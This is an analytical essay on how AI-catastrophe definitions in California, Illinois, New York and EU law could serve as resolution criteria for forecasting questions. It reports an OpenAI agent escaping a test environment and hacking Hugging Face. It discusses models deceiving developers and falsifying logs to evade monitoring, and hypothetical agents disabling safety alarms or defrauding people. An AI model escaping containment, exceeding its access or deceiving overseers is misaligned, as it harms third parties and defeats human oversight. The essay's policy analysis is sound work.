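# Legal definitions of AI catastrophe and serious AI incidents as criteria for resolving forecasting questions

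## What a forecasting question needs and what a legal definition supplies

Forecasters assign probabilities to questions about the future whose answers anyone can check later. Metaculus, an online platform, collects these probabilities from thousands of people and scores them once the answers are known. AI is one of its main subjects, and some of the forecasts people most want are about the worst things AI might do, such as killing a large number of people or disabling a power grid by a given year. A probability for such an event means little until forecasters agree on what would count, and "catastrophe" has no settled meaning.

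Since 2024, legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have had to define AI catastrophes or serious AI incidents in bills and statutes, and some of these definitions specify a number of deaths or a sum of money. They were drafted for regulators, and much of their wording is awkward when copied directly into forecasting questions.

### The parts of a forecasting question

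The question "Will an AI system kill more than 50 people in a single incident before January 1, 2030?" gives an event and a deadline, but that is far too little to score forecasts. It also needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that settle a question as yes, no or a number. Here, the criteria would have to define "AI system" and specify how close the link between the system and the deaths must be and whether a victim who dies in hospital a month later counts.

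A question also needs a resolution source, the publication, body or dataset it names as the authority for the answer. This could be an accident investigator's report or agreement among several large news organisations. Finally, it needs a resolver, the person or panel who checks the source against the criteria and declares the answer. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions, except that for a few very important ones the platform appoints a Resolution Council, a named individual or group with authority to decide.

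Sometimes the resolver cannot give an answer. Suppose a faulty update to a drug-dosing system leads to 60 deaths in twelve hospitals over three weeks. The facts are clear, but the example question does not define "a single incident", so forecasters could reasonably count the deaths as one incident or several. The resolver then annuls the question, cancelling it without an answer because its criteria do not fit the case. Metaculus has a separate label, "Ambiguous", for cases where the facts remain unclear, as they might after an air crash if nobody recovers the flight software. Forecasters receive no score in either case.

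Forecasting questions need careful wording because even ordinary words can lead to disputes over how a question resolves. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling dishes of cultured meat for under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was still unclear what "regularly sell" and even "restaurant" meant, and the dispute went to an arbiter. Words like "AI", "cause" and "incident" are much more ambiguous than "restaurant".

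Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a useful test, credited to the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a clairvoyant who looked into the future could say definitively whether the criteria came true. One of the guidelines' failing examples is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", since nobody knows how to tell one kind of AI goal from another. The example about 50 deaths does better, although a clairvoyant would still need to know whether "kill" covers cases where a person used the system as a tool.

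Metaculus also rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the subject is important enough to justify the time. It discourages questions about harmful acts, because someone with a large enough stake in the outcome could be tempted to cause the harm, but it makes exceptions where the public interest is clear. A question about mass deaths from AI presumably needs both exceptions.

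### What a statutory definition is for

Metaculus describes resolution criteria as "akin to a legal contract", which is a fair comparison because forecasters read the terms, decide whether to take part, and accept a score on those terms. Definitions in a statute instead determine when a duty, penalty or liability applies to the parties the law names. The list of definitions in the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, opens with "For the purposes of this Regulation" (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Those purposes are largely to set the rules under which companies may sell and use AI systems in Europe. California placed the definitions of its main AI safety law in the Business and Professions Code.

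The event that triggers a law can be quite different from a fact that the public can observe. Under an Illinois law enacted in July 2026, a company that builds the most powerful AI models will have to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the time limit as 72 hours from when the company learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that the incident occurred. The deadline therefore depends on knowledge inside the company. The company is also the first to judge whether the incident meets the definition, because its report must explain why the incident qualifies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

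A company could hold that belief wrongly, file a report that no outsider reads, or miss an incident altogether. The statute can still work in each case because an agency or a court can investigate afterwards and hear argument, whereas a resolver has only the information that is public on the day the question resolves.

An event can also resolve a forecasting question months before it leads to legal action. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from an isolated testing environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. A question on whether an AI agent would break into another company's servers on its own could have resolved that day. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed suit on November 16, nearly four months after the announcement.

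The resolution lag is the time between an event and the official act that would settle a question about it. In this case, four months had already passed when the complaint was filed, and a complaint only begins the case. Even a judgment might not help a forecaster. Bonta's theory is that OpenAI is a "public nuisance", a broad category in state law, and a judge could accept or reject it without applying a definition of AI catastrophe. Courts decide only what they need to resolve the dispute between the parties, so a case can end on the evidence, on jurisdiction or in a settlement without a ruling on the definition.

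### The main laws and where they stand

Four of the five texts below come from US states. Their duties apply to frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models using computing power above a set threshold. The fifth, a European law, applies its strictest product rules to high-risk AI systems, which are those put to particular uses such as hiring or medical devices. The status of all five texts in early December 2026 is as follows.

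- California's SB 1047, which used the term "critical harm" for mass casualties or very large damage, passed the legislature in 2024 but never became law, because the governor vetoed it, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts.
- California's SB 53, a milder successor built around "catastrophic risk", has been in effect since January 1, 2026.
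- New York's RAISE Act is also enacted law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and Illinois statutes as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.
- Illinois's SB 315 received the governor's signature on July 6, 2026, and most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.
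- The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and its definitions have applied since February 2025, but the obligations for high-risk systems will begin only in December 2027 and August 2028, after a postponement that the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes.

### Three ways to borrow from a law

A question writer can copy a ready-made definition or official finding into the criteria as a resolution template. A law can supply such a template in three ways, which differ mainly in who judges the outcome.

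A question writer can borrow only a figure from a legal definition. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The earlier example uses just the number of deaths: "Will a single incident caused by an AI system kill more than 50 people before January 1, 2030?" A resolver can usually count the dead from news reports, but the writer still has to define "AI" and "caused." The figure gains no special authority from appearing in a statute. Legislators chose it to decide what companies must plan for and report, and 40 deaths would be no less of a disaster. Dollar figures have a further weakness over long periods, since inflation reduces their real value every year. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* generally prefers inflation-indexed amounts for questions ten or more years out.

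A question writer who wants the law's own boundaries can copy the whole definition and leave the resolver to apply it, as in "Will an AI model cause a critical harm, as SB 1047 defined that term, before January 1, 2030?" The definition works even though the bill was vetoed. If anything, the veto helps, because no legislature will now amend the text while the question is open.

The resolver has to do a judge's work without witnesses, documents or opposing lawyers. For example, the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model caused in combination with other software if the model did not "materially contribute" to it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also finds this exclusion in the California and New York laws. If a long blackout involved an AI agent, an old control system and a tired engineer, lawyers could argue for years about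 whether the model materially contributed, and an administrator with 15 minutes would have to guess. A Resolution Council with relevant expertise might do reasonably well, but forecasters would then have to predict how the council would read the law as well as whether the event would happen.

The remaining option is to rely on an official body's judgment, as in "Will a California court or state agency publicly find, before January 1, 2030, that a critical safety incident under SB 53 has occurred?" The resolver then only has to read a document. Metaculus has run questions of this type successfully in other fields. In one, forecasters predicted when the World Health Organization would next declare an international public health emergency. It resolved as July 23, 2022, the day of the declaration.

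When a question depends on an official finding, however, forecasters have to predict what an institution will do, given its caution, workload and politics. The checklist tells moderators to consider whether they want to forecast a particular source or the "true answer", and it warns against questions that depend on somebody saying particular words. Its example of a poor question is whether any body of the US federal government would conclude that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Hubei. Officials under pressure tend to choose vague language, and forecasters then argue over whether it was strong enough. The checklist makes an exception for formal, well-defined terms, and a finding under a statute ought to qualify.

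But somebody must be responsible for making the finding. The World Health Organization can formally declare an emergency, while it is much less clear that any official must ever announce that an AI incident met a statutory definition. No official will do so for SB 1047, because it is not law. If the deadline passes without an announcement, the question resolves as no, whether no incident occurred or the case is still on appeal.

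### Coverage, causation, threshold, visibility and timing

Five tests show how well a particular law would serve as a template.

A legal definition covers only some developers and some uses of AI. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, nor to research and testing before a product reaches the market (except testing in real-world conditions). An autonomous weapon that killed 500 people would therefore fall outside the Act. The military exclusion is a sensible division of powers between the Union and its member states, but it leaves a serious gap in a question meant to cover AI catastrophe in general. The American duties also leave a gap, because a company that trains its models below the computing threshold is not a frontier developer, regardless of the harm its models cause.

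The definitions differ in the causal link they require between the system and the harm. Under the EU definition of a "serious incident", an AI system's malfunction need only lead to the harm "directly or indirectly", which could cover a wide range of events. The state laws exclude models that did not materially contribute, which suggests a narrower test. The same blackout might therefore qualify under one wording but not another.

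The threshold is the amount of harm a definition requires. One death is enough under the EU definition, whereas SB 53 requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The threshold affects the form of the question as well as its probability. Over several years and a whole continent, at least one death that somebody can trace indirectly to an AI system is close to certain, so forecasting the number of such incidents makes more sense. With a threshold as high as SB 53's, a yes-or-no question is usually more informative.

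Visibility is whether the public learns that the definition was met. Frontier developers in California send their incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025), and under the EU Act the provider of a high-risk system reports to a national market surveillance authority. Neither arrangement gives the resolver access to the report. Metaculus cautions that a question is biased towards "no" when it would take substantial research to show that the event happened, and a private filing is an extreme case. Under-reporting, where companies don't report every incident that meets a reporting rule, also biases questions towards "no".

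Timing includes both the resolution lag and the period when the law is in force. The answer to a question about reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems in Europe, closing in mid-2027, would depend mostly on the legislative calendar, because the obligations for those systems will not have begun. Statutes can also lose their force. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes Illinois and other states pressing on with AI laws six months after President Trump warned them not to. If Congress displaced those laws, which lawyers call preemption, a question that depended on a finding under one of them would lose its source. Metaculus normally replaces a defunct source with a functional equivalent, but it is hard to think of one for a California court applying a California law that no longer has force.

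## California's SB 1047: critical harms in a bill that was vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch their models off. Many of the duties depended on the term "critical harm". For example, the bill would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

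The definition changed during 2024, so anyone who copies it has to specify the version. An early version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, concerned a model's "hazardous capability" and covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. Its cyberattack category set only a damage threshold, so an attack that killed hundreds of people but caused little damage would not have qualified under that category. This section examines the final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the Assembly passed on August 28 and the Senate on August 29.

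### The four kinds of critical harm

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the definition requires that a weapon be created or used "in a manner that results in mass casualties". A resolver could learn from the news that a nerve agent had killed 200 people in a station. This part of the definition has no dollar threshold for damage, so a radiological device that hurt nobody but closed a port for a year would not meet it. An engineered virus that escaped from a vaccine laboratory probably wouldn't either, since nobody had made or used a weapon.

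Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure count as critical harms if they result in mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The model must have conducted the attack itself or given "precise instructions" for it. If a model found a flaw in a water utility's software and a human hacker worked out how to exploit it, lawyers could argue either way about whether the model's instructions were precise. "Critical infrastructure" means assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety "in the state". A local power grid in Ohio presumably would not qualify, but a payment network that Californians rely on might, wherever its servers are. A resolver who wanted a worldwide question would have to remove the phrase "in the state" from the definition.

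The definition also covers mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage resulting from a model acting with limited human oversight. The model's conduct must be something that, if a human did it, would be a crime under California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Helping or soliciting such a crime also counts.

The hardest part for a resolver is that the bill's test replaces the AI agent with a human but doesn't specify what that human knew or wanted. Suppose a chemical plant puts an AI agent in charge of cutting its costs, and the agent switches off an alarm that has been interrupting production. Gas leaks overnight and 80 workers die. A human manager who switched off the alarm knowing what it was for could face a manslaughter charge, while one who honestly took it for a faulty sensor might have committed no crime. A judge could look for the agent's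 knowledge and intent in its logs, or could ask what any competent person in the same position would have realised. The second approach works fairly well for gross negligence, which compares conduct with ordinary care, but not for intent, which there is no settled way to find in software.

An earlier draft avoided some of this difficulty by referring to a human "with the requisite mental state", which let the reader assume intent and compare only the acts. The final text omits those words. A resolver could restore them, or could drop the reference to crime and ask only whether the model acted without human approval and caused the harm. Either change would make the question easier to answer but would depart slightly from the legislature's definition.

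The last category covers "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. Legislators include such phrases because they cannot foresee every disaster, and courts can develop them case by case, but a forecaster has no cases to go on. Resolvers could reasonably disagree about whether a month without emergency calls across Los Angeles, or a rigged election, is comparable to $500 million of damage. A question that copies the definition would be better if it omitted this category or named a panel to judge it.

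### Mass casualties and $500 million

The bill does not define "mass casualties". The phrase has no agreed minimum, and "casualties" often includes the injured as well as the dead, so an explosion that killed 4 people and put 60 in hospital might count. A question writer therefore has to set a minimum number, as legislators later did in SB 53. A court could decide a case without one, because it would only have to judge whether that particular event was large enough.

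The $500 million figure is more precise, although "damage" is also undefined. After a cyberattack on a port, it might mean only the cost of repairing computers, or it might also include spoiled cargo and the lost sales of businesses waiting for deliveries. Such estimates can differ severalfold, and they keep changing for months. A resolver could easily apply the threshold to a $5 billion loss, but for a loss near $500 million, the answer would depend on which estimate the resolver chose.

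Inflation is a smaller problem. From January 1, 2026, the bill would have adjusted the threshold each year by California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. If prices rose by 3% a year, the threshold would reach about $563 million at the start of 2029. Since the bill is not law, no agency has a reason to publish the adjusted threshold, and a resolver would have to calculate it from the state's price data. Writing a fixed amount "in 2024 dollars" and naming the index is simpler.

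It is also unclear whether small losses add up to a critical harm. The cyberattack provision refers to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". The provision on criminal conduct has no similar phrase, though neither provision requires a single incident. In *What prevents SB 1047 from triggering on deep fake porn*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong asked how the law would treat fraud with cloned voices, given that some frauds reach $500 million, and suggested that a jury might value the harm from sexual deepfakes of thousands of children as highly. One answer is that the provision on criminal conduct does not cover a swindler who operates a voice generator by hand, because the swindler supplies human oversight. An AI agent that phoned 100,000 pensioners and stole from them on its own initiative would come much closer to meeting that provision. A question writer can settle in one sentence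 whether those thefts count as one harm or 100,000, for instance by counting all losses from one operator's campaign within twelve months.

### Which models count, and for how much of the harm

All four categories require that a covered model, or a derivative of one, "caused or materially enabled" the harm. A covered model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. The bill relies on the developer's reasonable assessment of that cost at average market prices, and outsiders often can't check the number of operations either. A trader on the prediction market Manifold pointed out in 2024 that nobody outside the companies really knew how many operations had gone into GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra. A resolver might therefore have strong evidence that a model caused mass deaths and still not know whether the model was covered.

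The list of derivatives includes unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned (trained further on new data) at a cost of more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, if a criminal spent $5,000 on fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards, the resulting copy would be neither a covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a drafting error, and a court could get around it by finding that the original model materially enabled the harm. A resolver has no authority to change the text, so a question writer should correct it in advance.

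"Materially enabled" is a broad test of causation that covers a model that helped a terrorist as well as one that acted alone. Three exclusions narrow it. One is the material-contribution clause, illustrated by the blackout example in the previous section. Another removes harms that do not stem from the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model. This removes little, because every model has a creator, but the bill defines a developer as a nongovernmental person or group, so harms from a model that a government laboratory trained itself would not count.

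The remaining exclusion covers information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. It matters most for weapons, since much of the relevant chemistry is in textbooks. A model might combine fragments from forty papers into a working method that was not public, even though every fragment was. A court might call experts to testify about how much difference the model made, but a resolver would have to guess. The exclusion may also grow with time, because the alternative source only has to be something other than a covered model. Instructions available from a small, free model would therefore count as public, and as small models improve, the definition would cover fewer harms from large ones.

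### What the public and the courts would have learned

A mass-casualty event would reach the news within hours, but the AI's part in it might stay hidden in company logs or a police file. Two of the bill's duties would have helped reveal it. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that critical harms resulting from their models' actions could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to those models. They would also have had to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general within 72 hours. That term covers events that demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, so a report would not have shown that a critical harm had occurred. According to the legislature's summary, the bill would have exempted safety protocols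 and audit reports from the public records law. The summary lists no such exemption for incident reports, so a journalist might have obtained one by asking.

Even if the bill had become law, a catastrophe might not have led to an official finding of critical harm. The attorney general could have sued over a violation of the act, and a violation that caused death or bodily harm to one person would have been enough for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. A judge could therefore have fined a company without finding that a critical harm had occurred. After a catastrophe, the central issue at trial would probably have been whether the developer took reasonable care.

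### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly to its choice of models. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive systems, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of large systems. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he did not object to the bill's definition of critical harm.

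His point about small models applies equally to forecasting questions. If a specialised biology model that cost $3 million to train helped somebody start an epidemic, few people would accept "no" as the answer to whether AI had caused a catastrophe. A question writer who copies the bill's definition can fix this by replacing "covered model" with "any AI model", which also removes the need to know undisclosed training costs.

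The veto affects the three ways of borrowing from a law differently. A question that takes only the $500 million figure is unaffected. One that copies the whole definition has a fixed text, but its resolver will never have a judge's ruling or an agency's guidance to consult, and the duty to make harms traceable does not exist. Where the text refers to regulators, it has a fallback. A state agency was supposed to set a new computing threshold by January 1, 2027, and the figure of 10^26 would continue to apply if it did not.

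A question that requires an official finding under SB 1047 can now resolve only as "no". *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the state assessed the hack under SB 53. Wiener has since argued that Newsom should have approved the original bill, but no official had any reason to assess the hack under its terms.

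California legislators have 60 calendar days, not counting joint recesses, to consider overriding a veto. The California State Assembly (2024) still listed the governor's vetoes as unfinished business on October 2. Manifold's market on whether SB 1047 would become law that session had already resolved as "no" on the day of the veto. No override followed, so the resolution was correct, but a careful resolver would have waited until the override period ended.

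### A market that depended on the bill becoming law

Manifold's users trade play money on the answers to questions, and the price serves as a probability. One of its markets, conditional on SB 1047 becoming law, was about whether an AI would cause $500 million of damage by the end of 2026. The title uses the bill's dollar figure but doesn't limit the question to covered models, critical infrastructure or criminal conduct, so a faulty trading program that lost a bank $600 million might have counted.

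The condition mattered more than the wording. Traders in such a market estimate how likely the damage is if the bill becomes law. If it does not, the market should resolve as N/A, Manifold's label for annulment, and the traders get their stakes back. The veto made the condition false 27 months before the deadline. After that, the market could not resolve "yes" whatever damage an AI system caused, and the forecasts could no longer be scored, however good or bad they were.

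Other markets on the bill spelled out this rule, but people applied it unevenly. A Manifold market on whether the bill would cover the models of more than ten organisations in 2029 used the bill's definitions word for word and was to resolve N/A after a veto. It was annulled on October 22, about three weeks after the veto. A companion market with the same clause, *If passed, will SB 1047 cover any Open Source model before 2029*, was still open at 45% in January 2025. Another, on whether legislators would raise the computing threshold before 2030, still showed 53% on Manifold in December 2025, although its rules called for N/A if the bill failed and a trader had asked the moderators to close it. That 53% was no longer a live forecast, because the veto had left the question without an answer.

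A writer can keep the condition and still get a result by listing every combination as a separate outcome. *Will SB 1047 become law? Will Meta open source Llama 4 (or equivalent)* did this with the bill and the release of an AI model. For the damage question, traders might have given these invented probabilities:

| | $500 million in damage | Less damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | 2% | 38% |
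| SB 1047 does not become law | 4% | 56% |

The chance of damage is then 2/40, or 5%, if the bill becomes law and 4/60, or about 7%, if it doesn't. After the veto, the top row falls to zero and the bottom row continues to the deadline, so the forecasts can still be scored. The gap between 5% and 7% would not measure the law's effect on safety, because a governor might be more likely to sign the bill if AI already looked dangerous.

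The computing-threshold market's creator considered making it multiple choice but decided against it, because traders would then have to predict whether the bill would become law as well as answer the question they cared about. That concern is fair, and the writer of a question about catastrophe can avoid the problem more easily by copying the amended definition into the criteria and stating that it applies whether or not SB 1047 becomes law.

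## California's SB 53: catastrophic risk and confidential incident reports

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second bill on frontier AI, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the first. The new law requires less of companies than the vetoed bill would have. The largest frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer must report certain incidents to the state.

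The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, defines two terms that a question writer might borrow. "Catastrophic risk" refers to harm that might happen, and "critical safety incident" to an event that has happened. The two are easy to confuse, and using the second in place of the first lowers the threshold from more than 50 casualties to a single injury, or to no injury for one type of incident.

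### Catastrophic risk

Section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property damage or property losses above $1 billion. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

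- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

"Will a catastrophic risk occur before 2030?" is not a usable question because the term describes a risk, which may already exist without having hurt anyone. Even a clairvoyant who saw 80 people die could not say whether the danger had been foreseeable the year before. A question writer can fix this by dropping the words about risk and asking whether a frontier model materially contributed to harm of that size by doing one of the things the law lists.

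The casualty threshold is fairly clear. It requires more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet it. But SB 53 does not define "serious injury", and a resolver would need a definition for an event with many minor wounds.

The damage threshold is narrower than the one in SB 1047, which referred only to "damage". SB 53 counts only damage to property or loss of property. Property can be intangible, which presumably includes stolen data and cryptocurrency. Section 22757.16 excludes "the loss of value of equity". If a cyberattack cost an airline $300 million in repairs and its investors lost $4 billion as the share price fell, only the $300 million would count. Sales that shops lose during a blackout are a harder case, because lost income is not obviously lost property. News reports tend to quote the largest available estimate of a disaster's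 cost, so a resolver would have to work out how much of that estimate is property damage or loss.

"Single incident" is a serious restriction. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, points out that one model might threaten hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times without those deaths arising from one incident. SB 1047 had no such requirement. A question writer who copies SB 53 therefore brings in the same ambiguity that would annul the question about 60 drug-dosing deaths in twelve hospitals. (Those deaths would probably fail the definition anyway, since a dosing error is not on the list of conduct.)

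LawAI notes that the list also excludes cyberattacks in which a human directed the model, however large the attack. If a criminal gang used a frontier model to shut down every hospital in a state, the definition would not apply unless the model had also escaped someone's control. The list omits manslaughter too. Gross negligence, which could be enough under SB 1047, is not enough here. But murder and theft still depend on a state of mind, so it remains difficult to show that software had intent.

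The definition has three exclusions. The one for public information improves on the one in SB 1047, under which instructions available from a small AI model could count as public. SB 53 excludes information only if a similar version is accessible from a source other than a foundation model, which is a general-purpose AI model of any size, so the spread of free chatbots doesn't narrow the definition. The other two exclusions cover lawful activity of the federal government and harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

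SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer. It drops SB 1047's $100 million cost condition, but outsiders still have to estimate how much computing a model used. As of January 26, 2026, LawAI could name only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. The number has presumably grown since, but "any AI model" is still safer wording for a forecasting question, as it was under SB 1047.

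Questions about the risk itself can use a different part of the law, which requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. Their frameworks must also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. "Will a large frontier developer publish an assessment before 2028 finding that a model crossed its threshold for biological weapons?" could be resolved from company websites. However, the companies choose the thresholds and may redact parts of what they publish, so the answer would partly depend on how cautious and open they are.

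### Critical safety incidents

The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and they require very different amounts of harm.

| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, on the most natural reading |
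| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

Under SB 53, a loss of control that breaks one person's wrist counts as a critical safety incident, so "Will a critical safety incident occur?" is a poor substitute for a question about catastrophe. The law doesn't define "loss of control," and a resolver would have to decide whether it includes a warehouse robot that ignores a stop command for three seconds and hits a worker.

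The category for materialised risks is closest to what most people mean by an AI catastrophe, but its wording is circular. Harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, and a risk is catastrophic only if it was foreseeable and material. After a surprising disaster, a company's lawyers could argue that no catastrophic risk had existed. I doubt that argument would succeed if 300 people had died, but a question writer can avoid it by asking only about the harm.

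*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) observes that a developer may notice the theft of its model's weights without being able to see the resulting harm, because the harm occurs outside its systems. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in March and someone uses the copy in November to make a toxin that injures a neighbour. The theft becomes a critical safety incident in November, but if the police never connect the toxin with the stolen model, the developer will not know that it has anything to report.

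Only the deception category applies without confirmed harm, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that this clause determines whether an event is reportable before any harm occurs. The model must deceive its developer, so lying to a customer doesn't count, and the deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the company judges first. If a model falsified its activity logs, one honest company might see evidence that the model could escape monitoring and file a report, while another honest company might see a clumsy shortcut and not file one.

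SB 53 defines both terms a second time, in section 1107 of the Labor Code, to protect whistleblowers. That version covers all foundation models, with no computing threshold, and counts the theft of model weights if it causes damage to, or loss of, property. Since the weights are arguably property, almost any theft of them might qualify. Under the Business and Professions Code, the same theft counts only if it causes an injury. Specialists can confuse the two versions. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, for example, uses the Labor Code's property wording when it describes what triggers a report. A question writer should cite the section number as well as the name of the law.

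### How a report reaches the state

Suppose that on March 3, 2027, engineers at a frontier developer discover that a model in internal use has been falsifying its logs for weeks. They conclude that this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The company has 15 days from the discovery, until March 18, to report the incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The duty applies to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue.

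If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company would also have to disclose it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be the police or another public safety agency rather than Cal OES, so companies may first report the most urgent incidents to an agency that publishes nothing about AI.

The company files through a portal that accepts confidential submissions from developers and members of the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The form must cover the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. The law does not require separate fields for deaths, injuries or damage, which a forecaster would most want to know. The company may amend the report if it learns more.

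Cal OES must review the company's report, and either it or the attorney general may send a copy to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist who requests one has no right to it. The exemption does not stop the company from announcing the incident, but if the company stays silent, the first public sign may be an addition to the total in an annual summary the following January, about ten months after the discovery.

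The law doesn't require Cal OES to announce whether a reported event met the definition. LawAI adds that the office lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour. A court is more likely to make a public finding. The attorney general can sue a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) for a civil penalty of up to $1 million if it fails to report an incident. To rule that a report was due, a judge would almost certainly have to find that a critical safety incident had occurred. But the parties might settle before a ruling, and the law sets no such penalty for smaller developers.

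Other cases under SB 53 would be less useful. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. A penalty for missing documents would not show that any incident had occurred, so the question "Will a court find that a company violated SB 53?" could resolve as yes without anyone having been in danger.

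### What the annual summary could settle

Beginning on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. California's register of required reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists that date as the first due date. SB 53 does not separately require Cal OES to publish the report, but the register has a place for a link, so a resolver can check there.

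The law does not require the summary to include a total or a breakdown by category. If Cal OES reports seven incidents without a breakdown, they might be seven deaths or seven falsified logs, so the total would be unsuitable for a question about the severity of AI harm. Comparing totals across years would not help, because a rise from 7 to 20 could come entirely from deception cases that injured nobody.

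Anonymization rules out questions about a named company, and because there are so few frontier developers, it may also require leaving out other details. If the summary listed one fatal loss of control, anyone who followed the news could probably identify the developer. Cal OES must also omit information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It could meet these requirements by merging categories or by writing "fewer than five", as statistical agencies often do with small counts. A question about whether the total was at least three could not then be resolved.

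A count of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies did not recognise or report what happened, or that the events they reported did not meet the definition. The last is a real possibility for 2026. Pho notes that the state said the OpenAI agent's intrusion into Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold, and CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes further disclosures by the company. None of these incidents has to appear in the summary, so the first edition could accurately report no critical safety incidents for a year in which AI incidents were regularly in the news.

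Submissions from the public could push the total in the other direction. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but it only "may" review reports from everyone else. The summary covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so a worried user's report might count if an official read it. If 40 people and one company reported the same event, Cal OES would have to recognise the duplicates. It would also have to decide whether to include reviewed events that it did not consider critical safety incidents. The law gives no rule for either choice, so a change in the office's practice could affect the count more than a change in AI systems would.

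Some incident reports may never reach California. Cal OES can adopt regulations that let developers comply by following a federal reporting rule at least as strict as the state's, even if that rule doesn't require them to report to the state. The office's page on the law mentions no such regulation so far. If Cal OES adopted one in 2027, the number of reports California receives could fall while the number of incidents rose.

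A question about the number of incidents during a calendar year doesn't match the annual summaries, which are organised by date of review. For example, a company that discovers an incident on December 20, 2027 can file on January 4, 2028, after the January 2028 summary is due. The incident would then appear in the summary due in January 2029, more than a year after its discovery.

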